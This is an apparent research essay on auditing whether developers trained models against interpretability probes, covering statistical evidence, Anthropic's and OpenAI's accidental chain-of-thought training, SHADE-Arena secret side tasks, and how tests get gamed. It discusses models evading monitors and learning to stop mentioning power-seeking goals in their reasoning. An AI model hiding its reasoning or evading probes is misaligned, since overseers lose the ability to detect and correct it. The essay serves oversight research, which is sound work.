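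Doctors face this problem when they give a patient two tests for one disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes how the combined error rates depend on the correlation between the tests among people with the disease and among people without it. The earlier formula for two detectors that miss the same lies applies here too. If two signs each appear in 10 percent of innocent models, with a correlation of 0.5, both appear in 5.5 percent of them, compared with 1 percent if the signs were independent. If each sign appears in 60 percent of guilty models, with the same correlation, both appear in 48 percent of them. Finding both signs is then 8.7 times as likely in a guilty model as in an innocent one, compared with 36 times if the signs were independent in both groups.

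To avoid having to estimate all these correlations, the auditor can combine the signs into one score and calibrate that score on controls. The simplest score is the number of signs a model shows. In this invented example, each sign by itself still appears in 10 percent of the 1,000 clean controls and 60 percent of the 1,000 positive controls, and the probabilities start from 10 percent:

| Signs shown | Clean controls | Positive controls | Ratio from counting | Ratio from multiplying | Probability from counting | Probability from multiplying |
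|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 840 | 200 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 70 | 200 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 24% | 12% |
| 2 | 40 | 200 | 5 | 16 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 50 | 400 | 8 | 216 | 47% | 96% |

Multiplying makes it look almost certain that the model with three signs was trained against interpretability tools, when the odds are roughly even. It also makes the model with no signs look safer than it is.

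Walker, Cowen and colleagues (2022), in *Honey authenticity*, discuss the same temptation in food testing, where laboratories judge from a honey's composition whether someone has added syrup. Three weak findings with ratios of 9 each would multiply to 729. If two findings are strongly correlated, Walker and colleagues suggest using only one, and they allow the analyst to pick the larger ratio. For the model with three signs, this rule gives 6, a little below the 8 from counting signs. But because the rule ignores tests that found nothing, it would also give 6 for a model with only one sign, where counting gives 2.9.

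No auditor will train 2,000 controls, and among 30 clean ones, only one or two would show all three signs if the rates in the table were right. The score therefore has to be simple. Ten yes-or-no signs have 1,024 possible combinations, most of which would never occur in the controls.

### Why sensitivity is the weaker figure

The auditor can estimate the false positive rate by imitating the developer's own training plan without a probe. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it depends on what an unknown violator did. Walker and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their examples, a legal minimum for an enzyme in honey, because every honey that breaks the rule falls below the minimum by definition. An auditor has no measurement that is guaranteed to identify every model trained against probes.

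Whoever trains the positive controls has to choose the probe, its weight λ, the number of training steps, whether to refit the probe, and whether to use it in the loss or as a reward. These choices can determine which signs appear. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, frozen probes produced a common shift in scores, while refitted ones rotated. A test for common shifts might catch every positive control trained against a frozen probe and miss all those trained against a refitted one.

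A supposed sign of training against interpretability tools can even be evidence against it. In the preference runs by Wehner and Fritz, the only model whose fresh probes fell below an AUROC of 0.9 was the one trained without a probe. If that were typical of preference training, low probe accuracy would have a likelihood ratio below 1 and would count in the developer's favor.

Research on finding hidden behaviors suggests that the training method can greatly affect how often they are found. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have the same 14 behaviors, using either documents that described the behavior or chats that demonstrated it, and then trained them not to confess. With the milder form of training against confession, interpretability tools raised an AI investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models trained on documents, but made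 almost no difference on those trained on chats. With the best tool overall, the investigator succeeded 86.6 percent of the time on the same document-trained models and 58.0 percent across all models. An auditor who had measured sensitivity only on those document-trained models, the easiest group, would have greatly overestimated it.

Positive controls can also show that a test misses most of what it should detect. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) check whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions by comparing its accuracy on the published wording with its accuracy on rewritten versions. When they trained four models on some of the questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording, but also by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen. The comparison can detect only the gap between these gains, about 6 points. Their rule for declaring contamination flags a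 planted ten-point advantage in only 5 to 11 percent of audits. Even if such a rule never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower a 10 percent prior probability only to about 9 percent.

Auditors often don't report how sensitive their tests are. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reviews methods for judging whether a whole dataset is contaminated and finds that none includes a statement of how much contamination the audit could have detected. For a compliance claim, the auditor should report sensitivity separately for each kind and strength of training against a probe.

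A test's average sensitivity may not show which breaches remain plausible after a clean result. Suppose the probability of a breach is 10 percent, split evenly between a frozen probe in the loss, which the test catches 90 percent of the time, and a probe used as a reward, which it catches 30 percent of the time. The average sensitivity is 60 percent, so a clean result lowers the total probability to 4.7 percent, as before. But the probability of a frozen probe in the loss falls from 5 to 0.6 percent, and that of a probe used as a reward only from 5 to 4.1 percent.

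Having few positive controls adds to the uncertainty. If the test catches six of ten positive controls, its sensitivity on that kind of model could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. With a false positive rate of 10 percent, a clean result would then lower a 10 percent prior probability that the model was trained against interpretability tools to between 1.5 and 8 percent. The test's true sensitivity could be even lower if the developer had tried the test beforehand and adjusted the model until it passed.

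### What each use of a result requires

A positive result can justify an investigation without being nearly strong enough to support an accusation. Suppose examining the training code costs $100,000, and uncovering a breach is worth $1 million to whoever commissioned the audit. If the examination would reliably find a breach, it is worth the cost whenever the probability of one is above 10 percent. The assumed positive result raises a starting probability of 10 percent to 40 percent, which is enough to justify the examination, but it raises a starting probability of 1 percent to only 5.7 percent, which is not.

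Walker and colleagues recommend marking a report as investigative if it doesn't state how strong its findings are, so that nobody treats it as a verdict. With invented figures, an auditor could write:

> *Investigative finding:* Probe P1 detected 31 percent of the lies in our test set, compared with 70 to 78 percent in our clean controls, so we ask to see the reward code and data filters from the final stage of training.

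A clean result supports the developer's claim only if the test has high sensitivity. With a false positive rate of 10 percent, a clean result cuts the odds of a breach tenfold only if the sensitivity is at least 91 percent. To show that sensitivity with 95 percent confidence, the test would have to catch 32 out of 32 positive controls, and the finding would apply only to the kind of training used in those controls.

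The wording should also keep to what the auditor observed. The Forensic Science Regulator points out that "I found none of the material" is a fact, while "None of the material was present" may not be. A defensible sentence for a clean result would be:

> We found no sign of training against probes P1 to P4 in the weights with hash H. The test we used detected 32 of 32 models trained with a frozen probe in the loss and 9 of 30 trained with a probe as a reward. It also flagged 3 of 30 clean controls.

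Readers also need to know what the auditor took on trust. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by disclosing that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of audit and notes that even a months-long audit at the second level assumes the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors. If the developer withholds information, the auditor should state how that affected the conclusion. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* distinguishes three ways to treat missing details: assume they support the developer, rely only on the evidence provided, or assume the developer chose what to share in order to persuade.

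An accusation needs far stronger evidence. Raising a 10 percent suspicion to 99 percent requires a likelihood ratio of 891, and starting from 1 percent requires 9,801. The Forensic Science Regulator considers a ratio above 1,000 unlikely for a single observation without a relevant, high-quality dataset. A test with 60 percent sensitivity reaches a ratio of 891 only if its false positive rate is below 0.07 percent, and confirming that rate would take more than 4,000 clean controls with no false alarms.

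It's easy to overestimate what a set of clean samples can establish. Walker and colleagues consider a marker that is present in every syrup and absent from 1,000 genuine honeys. They calculate that finding it in another honey gives a likelihood ratio of about 1,100 in favor of added syrup. But 1,000 clean samples are also compatible with a false positive rate of 0.3 percent, so a cautious ratio is about 330.

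The accused developer will also look for innocent models that the test flags. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, consider an auditor who tells a court that a company trained on sensitive data without permission. The company responds by showing that the auditor's method often flags very similar data that the model never saw. A developer accused of training against a deception probe could similarly show that the test flags models trained for honesty using a text judge. This is another reason to include such models among the clean controls.

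Choosing a probe at random before training, as in the earlier example with 1,000 probes, limits the false positive rate without thousands of controls. If it worked, the auditor could write:

> We chose one of 1,000 probes at random and gave it to the developer before training. The finished model evades that probe more than any of the other 999. If the probe had no influence on training, the chance of this result would be at most 1 in 1,000.

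If the test would catch half of such breaches, the likelihood ratio is about 500, so a positive result would raise the probability of a breach from 10 percent to 98 percent. That still wouldn't establish that the developer lied. The Forensic Science Regulator separates what someone did from whether it was an offense, and leaves the second question to the court. A model's weights can't show whether an engineer deliberately trained against the probe or reused a data filter without knowing that it contained one.

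## What two laboratories could tell after training on reasoning by mistake

The closest real cases to a developer breaking a promise not to train against probes involve written reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that it had accidentally given graders access to a model's chain of thought during RL. Each then had to judge whether this had changed the finished model. They had the training code and every checkpoint, so they could do more than most auditors.

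An auditor checking for training against a probe would also have to separate the effect of one unwanted signal from the effects of everything else in training. But these graders were there to score something else and may have ignored the reasoning, whereas a deception probe in the reward penalizes the same thing every time. Reasoning is also text that the model writes, so RL can directly make a particular sentence less likely, while a probe's score in the reward puts no such direct pressure on activations. The size of any effect on reasoning is therefore a poor guide to the size of an effect on activations.

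### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that an error had exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to reward code in about 8 percent of RL episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

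Redwood Research counts two previous incidents. Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to graders, apparently because it had no clear policy on whether to avoid this. Later, a separate technical error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Between those incidents, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its published report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". That may be true of Opus 4.5, which is not listed among the affected models, but Opus 4 had already been an exception to the practice.

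Zvi Mowshowitz describes the revised estimates that Anthropic published in August 2026 as lower bounds. Anthropic wrote that it had discovered the additional leaks "in further analysis", but the passages Mowshowitz quotes don't describe the analysis. Whatever first alerted the company, it almost certainly measured the problem by examining its training environments or logs, because it could hardly have estimated the share of affected episodes, or identified the kinds of task involved, from a finished model's weights.

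Redwood argues that Anthropic could have caught the 8 percent error cheaply, by having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If a share *q* of episodes exposes the reasoning, the chance that 100 examples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰

which is over 99.9 percent when *q* is 8 percent. For the August estimates, it varies a great deal:

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance of finding one in 100 examples |
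|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

Redwood thought a few hours of work should have been enough to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That was reasonable when the only published figure was 8 percent, but if the true share of affected examples for Opus 4.6 was close to 0.2 percent, a check of 100 random examples would probably have missed the error. According to Webull, a brokerage that published a summary of the August report, Anthropic's new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1 percent. At that level, a check of 100 examples would find a leak less than one time in ten.

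Reading one example from every training environment would probably be better. A fault in an environment's code is likely to affect most of its episodes, so it would be easy to catch even in an environment that supplies very few episodes.

Redwood also suggests a check that could be automated, in which a developer changes only the reasoning in a finished episode and computes the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, it must depend on the reasoning. Someone with access to the reward code could test whether the reward depends on a probe in the same way, by changing only the probe's score.

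### Whether the error changed Mythos Preview

Anthropic's evidence about the effect comes mainly from SHADE-Arena, a test of how often a model given an ordinary task and a secret side task can complete the side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long reasoning, earlier models succeeded about 0 percent of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8 percent. Anthropic called this a "modest but notable change" in the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. On a similar private test, which Anthropic considers closer to its own use of the model, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

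In April, Anthropic said it was plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it, but that it didn't know how much. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, meaning how well a monitor can catch misbehavior by reading it. He says that Anthropic cites SHADE-Arena in support of this, but sees no evidence that the reasoning became less faithful.

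The SHADE-Arena result is weak evidence by itself, because Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors. If an equally capable model trained without the error had a 40 percent chance of showing a rise this large, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1/0.4 = 2.5, reached only if the error always caused such a rise. On the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, that is too low to help decide the question.

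The amount of exposure fits the results. Opus 4.6 had little exposure, by the August estimate, and the models before Mythos Preview almost never succeeded at the side task. But capability rose along with exposure, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The later models might help, because Opus 4.8 had far less exposure than Mythos Preview. If a model as capable as Mythos Preview but with little exposure scored near zero, the error would be a much better explanation for the 3.8 percent.

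Anthropic also considered fine-tuning the model to do as well as possible on tests of secret-keeping. It rejected the simplest method, training directly against a monitor that reads the reasoning, because it expected the resulting scores to be unrealistically high. Anthropic raised the idea for another reason, but a model trained this way could serve as a positive control, since it would show how far deliberate training can raise the SHADE-Arena score.

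### OpenAI's scan and the tests that followed

OpenAI disclosed its own case in May 2026. It had built a system that automatically detects training on reasoning, and when it scanned past training runs, it found that some of the language models used as graders had seen the chain of thought. Redwood Research's review of an early draft of OpenAI's account describes the affected models and the evidence. The affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected.

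OpenAI first checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the graders' scores. It compared a grader that could see the reasoning with one that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that had slightly different prompts and couldn't see the reasoning. This rules out a large effect. But Redwood notes that two graders without the reasoning might disagree 3 percent of the time, in which case the comparison could miss an effect on 1 percent of answers.

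Redwood would have preferred a more sensitive measure, the average difference between the rewards from the two kinds of grader over several prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. This would show how much of the variation in reward came from seeing the reasoning. But an average can still hide how the lost points are distributed among answers. On a ten-point scale, the average loss is 0.01 points whether 1 percent of answers lose one point each or 0.2 percent lose five points each. If the answers in that 0.2 percent all mention the same forbidden thought, the second pattern is much more likely to teach the model to stop mentioning it.

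OpenAI's second check was on the models themselves, using tests from its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that measure how well a monitor can work from a model's reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI has since released datasets and code for these tests, so outsiders can run many of them, although some depend on private data. Only OpenAI can repeat the comparison across training, because it has the checkpoints.

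For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also reran the training without the fault and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. This rerun is a clean control, and it removes the confounding with capability that makes Anthropic's result so hard to interpret. With one run of each kind, though, an effect would be recognizable only if it were larger than the normal difference between two training runs. OpenAI didn't rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

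Finally, OpenAI described experiments in which it deliberately let graders see the reasoning and measured whether this changed properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. These properties didn't change with the amounts of RL it tried, and all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI measured, but pointed out that others might change faster.

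This is reassuring for anyone worried about the released models, but it also shows a problem for auditors. The experimental models were effectively positive controls, and the measurements didn't detect that they had been trained on reasoning. If a developer had trained on reasoning at this scale and denied it, a clean result on the same measurements would be almost no evidence for the denial.

OpenAI found the fault only because it examined the training runs. Later tests on the models showed no clear sign of it. OpenAI designed those tests to look for damage. A test designed to reveal how a model was trained might have done better, but nobody has shown that it would.

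Outsiders had also been too optimistic. Redwood had credited OpenAI with keeping optimization pressure off its models' reasoning. It had heard that OpenAI staff were working hard at this, and it pointed out that the models would write in their reasoning that they intended to misbehave. Its example came from o3, an older model, so it was weak evidence about GPT-5.4. But even if GPT-5.4's reasoning had been just as open, OpenAI could still have trained on it by mistake.

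### An effect too rare to measure

Redwood concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the additional concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. Much of the remaining concern was about effects that are important but rare. It gave the following example:

1. In 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, the model mentions in its reasoning that it has power-seeking goals.
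2. The grader gives it a lower reward in those episodes and nowhere else.
3. Over the course of training, the model learns to stop mentioning the goals. Its reasoning is otherwise unchanged.

Since the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, the share of all episodes in which the model loses reward for mentioning its goals is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or about 1 in 67,000. (Redwood's review gives the product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high.) Such a rare penalty would hardly affect how often the graders agree, and the monitorability score could stay the same because the model would still reason openly about everything else.

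The penalty might still be enough to teach the model, because frontier developers use so much RL. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 0.0015 percent would be 150 million tokens, or 50,000 answers of 3,000 tokens each. If the grader reacted to the reasoning in 1 percent of the affected episodes, a case Redwood considers in a footnote, the total would be 1.5 billion tokens.

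Redwood argues that even after scaling down in this way, the amount of RL could plausibly be more than almost all studies of how quickly RL damages monitorability have used. The correct figure for its main example makes this less convincing, since a research group could plausibly train on 50,000 answers. OpenAI's staff know how much RL they used, but the company treats the amount as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't do the calculation properly.

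An auditor who suspected this particular effect might not find it hard to detect. If a model mentioned such goals in 0.1 percent of its reasoning before the affected stage of training, 10,000 transcripts should contain about ten mentions, so finding none in that many transcripts from the finished model would be strong evidence of a change. OpenAI could measure the original rate on a checkpoint saved before that stage. Redwood thinks OpenAI may already have read enough transcripts to rule out this exact scenario. Guessing which rare thing to count is harder, because the model might have stopped mentioning something slightly different.

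Tests with probes have the same weakness. Suppose a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.95, and a model learns to evade it completely on one kind of lie that makes up 1 percent of the test set. If the probe does no better than guessing on those lies and works as before on the rest, its overall AUROC is

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.9455

No auditor would notice a fall of less than 0.005 among the much larger changes that ordinary fine-tuning causes. Reporting a separate AUROC for each kind of lie would help if the test set includes the right kind.

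Redwood estimated about a 3 percent chance that the training had made OpenAI's models suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly concerning. It thought a monitor reading the reasoning would probably still catch such a model when it tried to do something harmful. The larger concern was that researchers would miss evidence that the model was misaligned, and that later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem.

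That assessment depends on some trust in OpenAI. After Redwood's first comments, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions, but it still made several reassuring statements without sharing the evidence for them. Redwood wrote that the account would be "absolutely not convincing" if it assumed OpenAI had chosen what to report to persuade readers.

### Other causes of less open reasoning

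If an auditor found that a model had become less open in its reasoning, the cause might be something other than a grader that could read that reasoning. Redwood considers it very plausible that two other routes matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental training. One is that a new model inherits the tendency from an older one, since OpenAI, like Anthropic, sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of older ones. The other is RL on final answers, which can also affect the reasoning, so a model that learns not to say something to users may stop writing it in its reasoning too.

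Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put considerably less of their thinking into their reasoning text than OpenAI's do. He thinks this is largely due to Anthropic's training, but that the accidental exposure is not the main cause. He suspects that the models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output, and sometimes do their thinking in the output, where graders are supposed to look. If he is right, an auditor comparing the two companies' models could correctly conclude that training had put pressure on the reasoning of Anthropic's models, but would be wrong to attribute most of that pressure to the accidental exposure.

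The comparison model also has to be recent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. An auditor who compared a new model with one from a year earlier could therefore mistake an industry-wide trend for one developer's breach.

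## When the forensic test becomes a training target

Anthropic and OpenAI trained some models on reasoning by mistake, and those models did not face an outside test. If auditors start using a forensic test to decide whether developers have kept their promises, developers will have a reason to care how their models score on it. The error rates that auditors measured on control models may then no longer apply to the developers' models, because nobody adjusted or selected the controls to pass.

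Something similar reportedly happened in online advertising. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library as a "simple test" of how well it tackled scams. Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. This removed real scams from the results but, according to Reuters as cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), barely reduced the total. A Meta spokesperson rejected this account and attributed the removals to genuine enforcement. If Reuters is right, regulators could no longer learn much about the rest of Meta's ads from their searches.

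### How a test can influence training

A developer can train on a forensic test's score, adjust its training after each failure, or train several candidate models and submit only the one that passes. Training on the score takes a deliberate decision and, if the test uses probes, breaks the promise the test is meant to check, which is not to train against interpretability tools.

Developers can adjust or select models to pass the test without any bad intent. If an honest developer's model fails a test that flags 10 percent of innocent models, the staff will probably assume a false alarm, change the data or the random seed, and try again. Staff who don't know that one of their data filters contains a probe would do the same. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a discussion of how to keep models' reasoning readable, one participant expects that once many people have worked hard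 on a finished model, disputes over a test's methodology will be biased toward release. They also expect developers to try a bit of fine-tuning instead of repeating an expensive training run.

Using a test to select among finished models does less damage than training on its score if the models differ in the property being tested. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a developer with a list of training ideas, 90 percent of which produce misaligned models, and a test that 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones pass. If the developer trains on the test, a model that passes is probably still only 10 percent likely to be aligned, because the post assumes that a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. If the developer tests only finished models, discarding each failure and trying another idea, the model that eventually passes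 is 50 percent likely to be aligned.

Selection works in that example because each new idea might produce an aligned model. It often can't help with a compliance claim. If the developer's plan puts a probe in the reward, every candidate trained under that plan violates the claim, so selecting a candidate that passes only finds a violation the test missed. A failed test would still be useful if it led the developer to discover the probe and remove it before training again.

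### The arithmetic of selection

Take the test from the earlier examples, which catches 60 percent of violating models and flags 10 percent of innocent ones. A violating model passes with probability 0.4. If a developer trains *n* violating candidates and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.6ⁿ

which is 92 percent for five candidates. An honest developer that submits a single model passes 90 percent of the time. A clean result is then about as likely from either developer, and tells the auditor almost nothing:

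| Candidates the violator tries | Chance that one passes | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability of a breach, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.44 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 64% | 0.71 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 78% | 0.87 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 92% | 1.02 | 10.2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1.10 | 10.9% |

Adjusting after each failure can be faster still. If what the staff learn raises a violator's chance of passing from 0.4 on the first attempt to 0.5 on the second and 0.6 on the third, it passes within three attempts 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for three independent candidates. Anthropic found that its training monitor held up better against single attempts to evade it than against repeated attempts with feedback. The company also warns that iterating frequently against an evaluation can have an effect similar to training on it directly.

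A more sensitive test can remain informative after more hidden attempts. If a test catches 95 percent of violators, with the same false positive rate as the test in the table, a clean result at least halves the odds of a breach even when the developer has secretly tried up to 11 independent candidates. The test in the table does that only if there was a single candidate. An auditor could report this maximum number of candidates along with a clean result, much as *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden attempts a model's published lead could withstand.

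### Correlated candidates

Candidates from one developer usually share data, code and staff, so their results are unlikely to be independent. Suppose each violating candidate has a 40 percent chance of passing, and the scores behind the verdicts follow a joint normal distribution. The chance that at least one of five violating candidates passes is then 92 percent if their scores are uncorrelated, 75 percent if the correlation is 0.5, and 55 percent if it is 0.9. If all five always get the same verdict, the chance falls to 40 percent.

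Developers try many candidates when a public score matters to them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that before releasing Llama 4, Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 correlated versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation assumed.

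Outsiders can't measure that correlation because they never see the discarded versions. Even someone who had them could measure the wrong thing. In one family of fine-tuned models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled the answers to individual questions, but only 0.46 for the combined score that determined the ranking. The correlation for the combined score rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in one benchmark instead of single questions. For a forensic test, the relevant correlation is between the candidates' results on that test, and it may be low even if the candidates behave almost identically. Yang and Chen also recommend assuming the lowest correlation between any two candidates, not the average, because a single unusual version among many near copies still gives the developer another real chance.

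Even resubmitting an exact copy of a failed model gives the developer another chance to pass if the test has random parts. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A forensic test that used new texts for every submission would have the same problem, so an auditor should refuse to retest weights that have already failed.

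### What a record of attempts adds

Disclosing the number of candidates isn't enough. If every developer tests five and the auditor learns only that at least one passed, honest developers will almost always succeed and violators will succeed 92 percent of the time. Disclosure only lets the auditor recognize that the result is nearly worthless.

Disclosing every result can turn the same pass into strong evidence of a breach. If four candidates failed and one passed, and the results are independent, the likelihood ratio is

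(0.6/0.1)⁴ × (0.4/0.9) = 576

which would raise a 10 percent suspicion to 98 percent. With correlated candidates the ratio could be much smaller, because a single innocent cause, such as a safety dataset they all share, might make four of them fail. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about validation, makes a related point about alignment tests. A developer's training runs come from the same people and ideas, so each recorded failure should lower our estimate of how likely the next run is to be aligned.

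A log of submissions also has to be complete. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, with no option to retract, and limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for instance to three. But if a forensic test is public, a developer can run it privately on fifty candidates and submit one that passes, and the log will show only that attempt. Yang and Chen similarly warn that a declared count isn't enough to verify how a developer chose its candidates. The log is therefore much more useful when the developer can't run the test itself.

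Allowing one attempt per model has the same limitation, and it can penalize honest developers. With a false positive rate of 10 percent, a developer that releases ten models, none of them trained against interpretability tools, has a 65 percent chance of failing at least once and cannot retest the model that failed. The limit should also apply to each planned release, because a developer could otherwise train a model further and call the result a new model.

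### Keeping the test out of the developer's hands

Keeping the test secret prevents a developer from preparing for it or running it privately. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves a version of this for fairness audits, in which an auditor compares a company's answers with what an honest company would plausibly say. If the company knows exactly what the auditor considers plausible, it can always give answers that look both fair and honest. An auditor checking a compliance claim has an advantage if the developer hands over the weights, because the auditor can then run the test without revealing the questions.

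*Closed-Source Evaluations* goes further, proposing that trustworthy outside evaluators buy new interpretability tools and use them only to test frontier models. The evaluators would tell a developer that its model had failed, but not why. One commenter doubted that evaluators could risk announcing a failure without strong regulation behind them, because developers have so much more power. The proposal also leaves open who would monitor the evaluators. Researchers who can't see a test also can't find its mistakes, and they may not be able to use the tool for anything else.

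An auditor without the weights can hide the real test inputs in a larger pool. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) describes a fairness audit in which the company answers far more questions than the auditor needs and sends a digest that commits it to those answers. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers, using cryptography that hides which ones it chose. To conceal unfairness, the company has to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch. For a forensic test, a developer could compute activations for 100,000 texts, of which the auditor would use 2,000. The extra computing should be feasible, but the auditor would still need another way to confirm that the activations came from the released model.

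Even a secret test becomes less reliable with reuse, because each result reveals something about it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse (2015)* warns that analysts can easily overfit to held-out data when each new analysis depends on earlier results, and offers a method for reusing the data safely many times. *The Generic Holdout (2018)* points out that this method leaks information whenever an analyst proposes a bad hypothesis, so it can handle only a limited number of them. These guarantees concern statistical estimates, so an auditor can't use them to determine how many submissions a set of probes can withstand. Retiring each test after one or a few uses is safer. The auditor has to measure the new test's error rates, but can do so on the existing control models without training more.

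The people who know the test's details should also be separate from those who decide how to train the model. Otherwise, what they learn from a failure can shape the next training run even if nobody intends it to. This separation should apply to auditors placed inside laboratories too. It makes genuine failures harder to fix, because the staff who have to find the cause need the details. One compromise is to give those staff the details of a failed test only after the auditor has retired it.

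It may be easier to weaken the incentive than to reduce the leaks. The participant who worried about pressure to release also suggested that developers commit to publishing how well others can monitor their models, instead of committing to reach an acceptable score. Developers could likewise publish forensic results without setting a pass mark for release. A bad result would still hurt the developer's reputation, so some pressure would remain.

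### Secrecy and the right to contest a result

A developer that isn't allowed to see the test can't easily challenge its result. The auditor might have made a mistake, or tried many tests and reported the one that came back positive. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests that each flag 10 percent of innocent models, an innocent model has an 88 percent chance of failing at least one. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* raises a similar concern, that enough searching might make any model look misaligned.

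The auditor can publish a hash of the test before receiving the model, so that when it later reveals the test, anyone can check that the texts, probes and thresholds haven't changed. This takes almost no effort, but the auditor also has to say in advance which test will count. Otherwise it could publish hundreds of hashes and reveal only the test that found something. A hash doesn't stop the test from leaking or show that the test is any good.

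American bank regulators have faced the conflict between secrecy and accountability for years. The Federal Reserve's annual stress test estimates whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and the results affect how much capital they must hold. Several business groups sued because they considered the test unlawfully opaque, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. The Federal Reserve then proposed, in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), to publish full documentation of the models every year and take public comments on the scenarios before using them. Better Markets, an advocacy group, objected that banks were already gaming the test with the available information and that full disclosure would make it ineffective. The Federal Reserve adopted the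 reforms in September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

Disclosure in advance would probably harm a forensic test more than a bank stress test. A bank that prepares for a published scenario by holding more capital becomes safer, whereas a developer that prepares a model for a published forensic test changes only the evidence about how it trained the model.

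An auditor could instead keep the test secret until there is a result to contest:

1. The auditor prepares 50 versions of the test, measures their error rates on controls, and publishes those rates with a separate hash for each version.
2. The developer submits the model it plans to release, and the auditor adds the submission to a public log.
3. A public random draw then selects one version.
4. The auditor runs that version and publishes the result, whatever it is.
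5. The developer receives the version, checks it against the hash, and can appeal, for instance by showing that it flags innocent models. The auditor never uses that version again.

Each audit uses up one version of the test, and revealing that version may reveal a lot about the others. Results from Natarajan and colleagues suggest that 50 probes trained with similar instructions might amount to only a few different tests.

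A successful appeal should lead to a retest with another version of the test, which also gives violators a second chance. Suppose that 90 percent of wrongly flagged developers and half of flagged violators win their appeals, and that the retest is independent of the first test. The share of honest developers whose final result is positive would fall from 10 to about 2 percent, while the share of violators who pass would rise from 40 to 52 percent. A clean result would then lower a 10 percent estimated probability of a violation to 5.6 percent instead of 4.7. That seems a small loss of evidence in return for sparing four out of five of the developers who would otherwise be wrongly flagged.

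## Training records compared with internal forensics

A forensic test infers from the finished weights how the developer probably made them. A training record lets an auditor check a training step directly by rerunning it with the same starting weights, data, random seed and code. If the code contains no probe and the result matches the recorded weights exactly, the auditor can rule out that a probe penalty changed that step, which no measurement on the finished model can do.

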